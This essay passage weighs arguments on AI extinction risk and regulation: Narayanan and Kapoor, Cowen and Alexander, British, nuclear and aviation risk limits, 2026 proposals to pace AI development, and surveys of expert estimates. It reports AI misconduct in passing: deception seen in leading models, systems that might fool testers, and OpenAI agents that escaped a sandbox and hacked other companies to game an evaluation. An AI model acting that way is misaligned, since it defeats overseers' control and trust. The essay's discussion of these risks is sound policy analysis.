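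Thierer's practical arguments bear on her case more directly. He thinks many countries would never give up capabilities that their rivals were building, and that software is much harder to control than uranium. He also worries that enforcement, through mass surveillance or air strikes on data centres, could create worse dangers than it removed. The world's nuclear stockpile has shrunk from more than 63,000 weapons in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, but Thierer says nobody can tell how much of the decline is due to treaties and how much to the expense of making such weapons. The largest AI training runs are also expensive, and they need specialised chips, which Scher and colleagues want governments to track. Thierer's objection will be stronger if the hardware needed for a dangerous system keeps getting cheaper.

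### Why AI might change the world slowly

Thierer's argument would apply to almost any invention, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one specific to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed society. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. They expect the large economic effects to take decades.

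Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after the first power stations, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but companies have spent more than two decades on self-driving cars, because a car can't safely learn by trial and error on the road. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate when the company tested it, but it missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Even chatbots have spread less than headlines suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

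Narayanan and Kapoor think this argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because they expect harm to come mainly from the use of AI systems. But while a hospital may need a regulator's approval to use a new system, an AI company can use one in its own research the day it is ready, and criminals don't ask for approval at all. Slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection if the danger begins inside the companies.

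Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a dangerous system would get the chance to do much damage. An AI can be very capable without having much power, and they would focus on limiting its power. A company can give each system access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs. If a robot stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch some quickly, people would stop using it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

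A deceptive system might behave well in such early jobs and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. This is probably where they differ most from Yudkowsky and Soares. If a superintelligence could reliably fool its testers, good behaviour in minor jobs would be very weak evidence that it was safe to give it more important ones.

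Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from an AI with unintended aims a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed this kind of risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it was on course to hit.

Even a speculative risk calls for care until someone has found out whether it is real. A sensible person checks whether a pistol is loaded before pulling the trigger. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's path without bringing it closer, but companies learn about advanced AI largely by building it.

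### Resilience or restriction

A society builds resilience by preparing in advance, so that an accident or attack does less damage whatever its cause. For example, an AI asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely mainly on spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff, which also work against human fraudsters. They would guard against biological weapons by controlling dangerous materials and equipment, and they want defenders to have powerful AI to find weaknesses before attackers do.

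They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself, for example by funding research into how criminals actually use AI, requiring companies to report failures, and paying researchers who disagree to work together. They do not want governments to weigh estimated chances of catastrophe, because they think such estimates have no sound basis.

Their main difficulty is that some policies that help if they are right would do harm if they are wrong.

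| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning systems, failure reports, protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| More competition, several regulators, open models that anyone can download | Helps | May make AI harder to control |
| Licences to build powerful AI, export controls, bans on open models | Concentrates power and weakens defences | May be necessary |

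Narayanan and Kapoor reject the policies in the last row. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian. If only a few companies could build powerful models, one flaw might affect everyone who relied on them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would lose the access they need to study safety. A society that had relied on keeping AI in a few hands would also be badly prepared if someone stole a model.

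They also object on principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Nora could use the same argument against them, since she can reasonably reject the belief that companies will keep AI under control, and a failure could kill her too.

They recommend the policies in the first row without reservation and those in the second more cautiously, saying governments should be ready to change course. But they also say policymakers should prefer measures that do no harm if the assumptions behind them prove wrong, and neither open models nor licences meet that standard. Changing course would also be difficult, because nobody can recall a model that people worldwide have downloaded. A government can repeal a licensing law, although companies that had grown powerful under it would probably resist.

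### How the argument has fared in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about adoption, so a more capable model doesn't refute it. Consistent with this, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that readers who came to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood their argument.

In July 2026 Narayanan defended the framework to an audience of AI researchers, many of them anxious about how quickly AI was learning to do their work. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says the framework remains correct "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. He takes this possibility seriously but isn't "particularly losing sleep over it", and he argues that nothing a company might achieve in its laboratory would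 suddenly put everyone out of work.

That last claim may well be right, but it is about jobs, and Nora is worried about extinction. The condition is also significant. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for recursive self-improvement but thought AI would more likely take over AI research gradually. Since then, the evidence has shifted towards recursive self-improvement. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) concludes that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support, though it is less clear how far this would speed up AI or create severe risks. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates the direction of AI from the speed and scale of the change, and warns against dismissing people who expect superintelligence within a few years. If the framework holds only until AI can improve itself, governments need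 to know whether they would see that coming and could still act.

### Can anyone foresee the results?

The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar conclusion without predicting that AI will spread slowly. In *There is no turning back on AI* (2023), he argues that nobody can foresee the long-term results of a radical technology. The first printers did not foresee that their invention would contribute to both the scientific revolution and Mao's Red Book, but anyone replaying history would still choose the printing press. Before people used fire, someone could easily have argued that it would burn everything down. Cowen therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely.

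Cowen also offers a reason why intelligent people talk themselves into expecting disaster. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story about destruction is short and clear, while nobody can describe in detail how a changed world would hold together. The longer people argue, the more pessimistic they become. This is a useful warning, but the premise also supports the pessimists. If destruction is easier, disasters may be more likely as well as easier to describe.

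The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody could predict what the aliens would do, but that would not be a reason to relax.

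Alexander also rejects the argument that extinction is unlikely because it is only one possibility among many. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they might all be dead, but thinking of another harmless story doesn't reduce the danger. If it did, someone who listed a hundred possibilities could put the chance that the aliens kill us at 1%, and someone who listed more than two hundred could put it below 0.5%. A lack of proof doesn't make the chance zero either. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

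Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, and complains that Cowen calls it a "distant possibility" without giving a number. But Alexander's own rule of assigning a 50% probability under total ignorance can produce inconsistent results. A person who knew nothing about AI could assign 50% each to extinction, utopia and anything in between, which adds up to 150%, so ignorance alone doesn't justify any particular number.

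Alexander fairly criticizes much of Cowen's essay but overlooks its best argument. Cowen expects readers to ask whether they would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. People who stop AI will face an unpredictable future without its benefits, which might include help against other dangers.

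This makes waiting look less safe, but it doesn't make the two choices equally dangerous. Few people think going without superintelligence for a while would carry anything like a 10% risk of extinction. Cowen himself also expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and thinks international cooperation is not an option. If radical agnosticism rules out confident predictions of doom, it should rule out these forecasts too.

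Apart from its agnosticism, Cowen's position is mostly about the burden of proof, like Thierer's. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks people who fear extinction need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power to reduce a risk that is far from certain.

### Which past cases count?

Cowen's examples appeal partly because humanity survived the printing press and fire. Alexander imagines someone arguing that because none of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has killed everyone, the risk from the next is about zero. He responds with a different set of cases, in which a more intelligent human species succeeded an older one. This has happened about a dozen times, and the older species disappeared each time, so the risk is about 100%. People on the forum LessWrong call this exchange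 "reference class tennis".

Neither past inventions nor early human species are a good match for superintelligence. No invention so far could plan or resist correction, and no early human species designed its successor or could switch it off. People will choose the inventions if they think of AI as a tool and the species if they think of it as a rival, so the comparison does little to settle their disagreement.

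Even if the inventions are the right comparison, we can't infer very much from them. If each of a hundred inventions had carried a 1% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would have been 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 3% each, it would have been about 5%. Surviving all hundred is therefore decent evidence against an average risk of 3% or more, but hardly any evidence against 1%, and the risk from an unusual invention could be far from the average. Survivors would also see a perfect record if the risks had been much higher, because extinction would have left no one to observe it.

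Humanity's long survival is evidence that natural dangers such as asteroids pose a low risk of extinction. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* considers a 1 in 500 risk of natural extinction per century. At that rate, humanity would have had less than a 2% chance of surviving the past 2,000 centuries, so the true risk is probably lower. The same reasoning doesn't work for man-made dangers, which are too recent. Nuclear weapons were the first technology that could have destroyed most of the world's population, and people have already come extremely close to using them on that scale.

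### When the first failure may be the last

Trial and error works only if people survive their mistakes. Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis where a miscalculation can do only limited harm, which is true of most of the products Thierer wants to protect. But if superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake through lawsuits or product recalls.

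The threat of a lawsuit can make companies careful, but it weakens as the possible harm grows. A company worth $100 billion that did $1 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so its shareholders would have too little reason to prevent the rest. *Radical Optionality* similarly describes the gravest risks from AI as costs to other people, which markets handle poorly.

Resilience is more promising, because much of the work happens before anything goes wrong. If a society has three defences that each stop nine attacks in ten, and they fail independently, only one attack in a thousand will get past all three. But the defences may not fail independently. If one attacker in twenty is clever enough to beat any defence of this kind, at least that proportion will get through, however many layers there are. Resilience is therefore a good strategy against criminals and faulty software,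 which vary in ability and often fail in small ways first. It offers much less protection against a superintelligence that can study the defences and wait.

Some people who expect superintelligence still prefer to go ahead. Dean Ball, who had worried that the Statement on Superintelligence would block existing research, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. He doubts that it would be godlike, and worries more about people gradually losing control than about a rogue AI. He would wait until a problem is clearer before regulating it, because early rules are hard to undo and might cause the outcomes they were meant to prevent. In the meantime, he would rely on several layers of technical defence.

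Nora could support nearly all of those defences, since they would be useful with or without a halt. She would object to waiting, which makes sense only if the problem becomes clear while people can still correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to be ready to change course has a similar weakness, because a government can't stop a dangerous training run at short notice unless it already knows where the chips are and has the legal power to turn them off. It would have to arrange both while the danger was still in doubt.

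## The case for risk limits and staged development

Refineries, nuclear power stations and airliners can all kill people, so governments set a level of risk they will tolerate, make operators show that they meet it, and inspect them. Few people think governments must either ban these technologies or wait for a disaster before making rules. Some people want to regulate AI the way governments regulate these industries, with rules that tighten as systems become more capable.

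Nora could support this, since a limit would settle how safe a technology has to be before it goes ahead. The approach also rests on the idea that developers can reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk from AI depends heavily on how carefully companies build it and how well societies govern it, and that the right choices could make the risk "very small". He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

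Amodei doesn't say how small. Regulators of older industries had to choose a number.

### What British regulators tolerate

In his 1986 report on a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power. He also said that public opinion should be the basis for evaluating risk. HSE noted that this use of "tolerable" was new. It described a risk that people will live with to secure some benefit, so long as somebody keeps it under control.

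The 2001 edition of HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach beyond the nuclear industry. It divides risks into three regions:

- A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, is unacceptable except in unusual circumstances.
- A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable.
- A risk in between is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

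HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was about the most that British workers in dangerous jobs ordinarily accepted. Members of the public haven't chosen the risk and don't earn a wage from it, so HSE set their limit ten times stricter, at 1 in 10,000, which was close to the average person's yearly risk of dying on the roads at the time. Both limits come from what people already tolerated rather than a calculation of what they ought to accept.

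In the middle region, an operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of being killed by it each year, and a new valve would halve that risk for 20 years. The valve would save 1,000 × 1/40,000 × 20 = 0.5 lives. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, so the valve is worth about £500,000. If the valve cost £600,000, the company could refuse to buy it under an ordinary cost-benefit test, but HSE's rule would require the purchase because the cost is only slightly greater than the benefit.

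Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that companies don't always use these numbers properly. One easy mistake is to apply the whole limit to each hazard separately. A neighbour exposed to ten hazards at 1 in 20,000 each faces a total risk of about 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit.

### Reactors and aircraft

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that living near a reactor should not add significantly to the risks people already face. It set two numerical objectives for an average person near the plant. The risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents, and the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Many companies had argued for 1% instead of 0.1%.

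Americans at the time had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first objective was about 1 in 2 million. It applies to people living within a mile of the site boundary (Kadak, 2008, *Safety Goals*). The policy was not a regulation, so a plant could not break the law simply by missing an objective. But in 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough" (NRC, 1998).

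The aviation standard requires that each system failure that would probably destroy an aircraft and kill most of the people aboard be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about 1 in a billion per flight hour. They based this figure on past accidents. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them.

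If 1,000 aircraft of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, any particular failure of this kind would have about a 9% chance of ever happening. Regulators also forbid designs in which a single failure could destroy the aircraft, however unlikely that failure is.

| Limit | What it covers | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| UK, workers | One worker's risk of death | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| UK, public | One person's risk of death | 1 in 10,000 a year |
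| US nuclear, accidents | Prompt death of an average person living within a mile | About 1 in 2 million a year |
| US nuclear, cancer | Fatal cancer in an average person living within ten miles | About 1 in 500,000 a year |
| Airliners | One type of catastrophic system failure | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |

### A 5% chance over 50 years

A 5% chance of being killed by AI in the next 50 years, spread evenly, is 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 a year. This is ten times the British limit for the public and about 2,000 times the American objective for reactor accidents. It equals the British limit for workers, who can change jobs to avoid the risk. To meet the limit for the public, the risk over 50 years would have to fall to about 0.5%, which is one-twentieth of Nora's 10%.

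Spreading the risk evenly across years may also understate the danger in some of them. The NRC noted that its objectives are annual averages, although the danger at a reactor can be substantially higher for a short time, such as when operators partly drain the cooling system for maintenance. It suggested that a separate goal might be appropriate for those periods. If most of the danger from superintelligence came in the year somebody first launched it, the risk that year would be close to 5%, or 500 times the public limit.

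These limits apply to one person's risk of death. Regulators usually add a further limit for accidents that could kill many people at once, because a large plant might expose thousands of people to a risk that is small for each of them. According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, society may also want to control risks that offend its collective sense of fairness, such as the risk of a major disaster. HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. It based that figure on the risk people had tolerated around the refineries and gas terminals at Canvey Island, on the Thames. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction is five times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people.

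Dutch guidelines set stricter limits for accidents that would kill more people. They allow a plant at most a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing ten or more people, and at most a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 100 or more. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be 100 times less likely. Nobody designed this rule for extinction, and extending it to 8 billion deaths would give an absurdly small limit, as happened with Price's rule. But no plausible adjustment for the number of deaths would make the limit for extinction looser than the limit for one person.

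A better objection is that these limits suit industries whose benefits are modest compared with a human life. People near a power station get electricity, which they could get in other ways, whereas the superintelligence Bostrom describes might save them from dying of old age. That could justify a much looser limit, if the people exposed to the risk agreed to it.

### Rules about what AI can do

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that the most advanced models should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do, and that governments should be able to block a model that fails.

 

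AI companies' own safety frameworks are built in stages, but they don't set a numerical limit on risk. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to such harm easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model has "Critical" capability if it could open up entirely new routes, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels.

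Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to stop training more capable models if the company's safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while rivals continued. Elon Musk's xAI published numerical limits in 2025, including one that its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for certain dangerous information. That limit applies to how often a model answers such requests in a test, and nobody knows how it relates to the chance of a catastrophe.

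The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to how the older industries handle risk. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter must define risk tiers by what a model can do, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They may give the estimate in words, and each company chooses its own standard of acceptability. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, although LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that this duty depends on the definition of an incident.

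California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. HSE's limit for major accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but unlike SB 53 it sets a maximum frequency of once in 5,000 years.

None of these companies or governments has set a maximum probability of catastrophe, and AI regulation has no equivalent of the 1 in 10,000 limit. Their thresholds resemble the first stage of chemical safety law, which determines who must submit a safety report. Under Britain's rules for major accident hazards (COMAH), a site that stores 25 tonnes of chlorine must submit one. The operator must then show that it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in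 COMAH* builds on the same three regions of risk as the nuclear rules.

### From an open letter to a delayed model

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident rattled even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who then said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

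A week later, employees of the leading AI companies released an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It gathered more than 1,200 signatures, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability arrives.

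In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for companies to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because he thought studying the models of the day to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

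Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees, as banks sometimes do with supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, and on 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But eleven weeks after the essay there were still no new laws (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

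Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law that would require companies to submit to outside testing and to assess the risk whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The government could block a model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", but Amodei gave no figure for what level of risk is unacceptable.

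He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

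Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, and says Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. This is the main weakness in the comparison with older industries. Good management makes a refinery safe because engineers understand refineries. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, a company could follow every procedure and still cause a catastrophe.

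### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Sacks argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of audits and assessments, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that a business that makes many small custom models can't.

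This warning is fair for any law that applies to every company. A $5 million assessment costs 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small companies. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Lawfare notes, although startups dispute that this spares them the burden. However, an exempt company might download a powerful, publicly available model and remove its safeguards.

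Sacks's charge is weaker against a waiting period or a delay in training, which mostly hold back the leading companies. It also doesn't settle whether the danger is real, because Amodei could be right about the risk and still profit from the remedy.

### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if somebody can stop a company at a limit, but fair if the limit moves whenever companies want to pass it.

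OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested perplexity as a measure. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the right word a probability of 1/4, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice between four equally likely words. A better model might give the right word a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2.

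In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR points out that perplexity has an advantage over the caps on computation that Scher and colleagues propose, because it reflects many of the yearly efficiency gains that such caps miss. The researcher is not sure that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve problems. Loss measures only the first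 stage of training, so a company at the limit could keep the same basic model, give it far more reinforcement learning, and sell a much more capable system with the same loss.

These are strong objections to using perplexity as the only limit. They matter less if regulators also test the finished model, and Pachocki had proposed using loss alongside other measurements.

### How much time would the proposals buy?

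Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have estimated how long several of these measures would delay more dangerous AI. The first three estimates below are medians from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and the last is a rough estimate from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in training | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
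| A 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | About 2 weeks before AI research is fully automated |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months before AI research is fully automated |
| A 15% cap on the share of computation that goes to making AI more capable | About a year before an intelligence explosion |

A six-week delay gains only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly low, and all these figures are very uncertain. But even if the estimate were ten times too low, the gain would be under five weeks.

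Olle Häggström earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and understood Amodei to be proposing a reduction to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revises that figure to 85 km/h. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as a small first step, and it would be unfair to judge his whole plan by what one company can do alone. His proposed law would do more, but Lifland expects that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, which probably requires an agreement with China.

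### Limits that nobody can measure

A regulator could copy HSE's number and require developers to keep the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year, but compliance would be hard to check. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Meeting the aviation standard this way would take 3 billion flight hours, or more than 300,000 years in one aircraft.

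Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by calculating the failure rate. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can calculate this only if they know how often the parts fail and whether they fail independently. AI developers have no list of parts with known failure rates, and a model that recognised when it was being tested could behave well in all 30,000 tests.

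Regulators could instead ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system will not cause serious harm. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them for approval. Westover expects companies to keep acting dangerously, but with the auditors' approval. This would also be a kind of regulatory capture, though not the kind Sacks has in mind.

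The auditors would also need staff and equipment. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a proposal for the US government's AI standards centre to assess models before release. The requirement would bind companies only as far as the centre could keep up with them.

Even if risk can't be measured precisely, a limit can be useful when the best estimates are far above it, as Nora's 10% would be. The limit helps least in close cases, because an auditor who can't tell 0.1% from 2% can't say whether a developer has complied.

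In those cases, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If developers must show that they meet the limit and nobody knows how, the limit works as a ban, and Nora ends up enforcing something close to Felix's rule. If the government must show that a developer exceeds the limit, it permits almost everything. Amodei wants a well-defined process for blocking models, but the phrase "unacceptable risk" doesn't specify who would have to prove what.

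One alternative is to limit something that inspectors can count. Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors verify the figures. In their example, a company that uses 64% of its computation to make AI more capable would cut that to 19% and put the rest toward serving customers and safety research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a similar breakdown of the company's computing, which outside evaluators are to monitor. A waiting period would be even simpler to check, since an evaluator inside the company could see whether anyone had used a new model too early.

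Any such number will be partly arbitrary. LawAI answers that a speed limit of 65 miles an hour rather than 66 is also somewhat arbitrary, and that legal thresholds are useful anyway. That is true, but road engineers have crash records that show roughly how many lives a lower speed limit saves, and nobody has such records for computation. A company could comply perfectly with a 15% cap and still build something that kills everyone, though it would take longer.

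Westover accepts this, and would slow down anyway while researchers develop a science of risk assessment. He argues that a driver heading towards a cliff shouldn't wait until the edge to test the brakes. Nora could agree to a cap on those terms without knowing whether the risk was 5% or 20%, but she would need a reliable estimate to decide when to lift it.

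## Can expert estimates of AI catastrophe be trusted?

Nora's argument depends on the experts' 10% being more than a guess. Since 2022 researchers have asked thousands of people to estimate the risk, and the answers have ranged from 0% to 100%.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 they emailed people who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. They described the survey only vaguely, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, and offered $50 for taking part. Their emails reached 18,459 researchers, and 2,778 (15%) replied.

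Nearly all respondents answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause given in the question | Median | Mean | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

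The figures in the last row should not be the highest. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Each respondent saw only one question, so none contradicted themselves, but naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Other answers varied even more with the wording. The surveyed researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed nearly a million-fold depending on how interviewers asked the question.

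The low response rate matters less than it might seem. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that worried researchers were more likely to reply and found no large effect. Even if they missed one, and nonrespondents were only half as likely as respondents to give a chance of at least 10%, the 47% in the first row would fall to about 27%, still a large minority of the profession. The journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) lists some less worried groups, including AI researchers surveyed in 2019, whose median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

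The survey is therefore good evidence that many AI researchers take extinction seriously, but poor evidence for any particular probability. It also doesn't show whether the worried researchers know more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning these ideas may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them.

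### Superforecasters against specialists

AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, partly to find out whether better forecasters would give different answers. The 169 participants were either specialists in dangers such as AI and nuclear war or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams and could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others.

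The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI specialist put it at 3%, about eight times as high. The specialists also disagreed sharply among themselves. A quarter of them said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for specialists and superforecasters to reach agreement by combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. They didn't agree, and even the most active participants seldom changed their minds.

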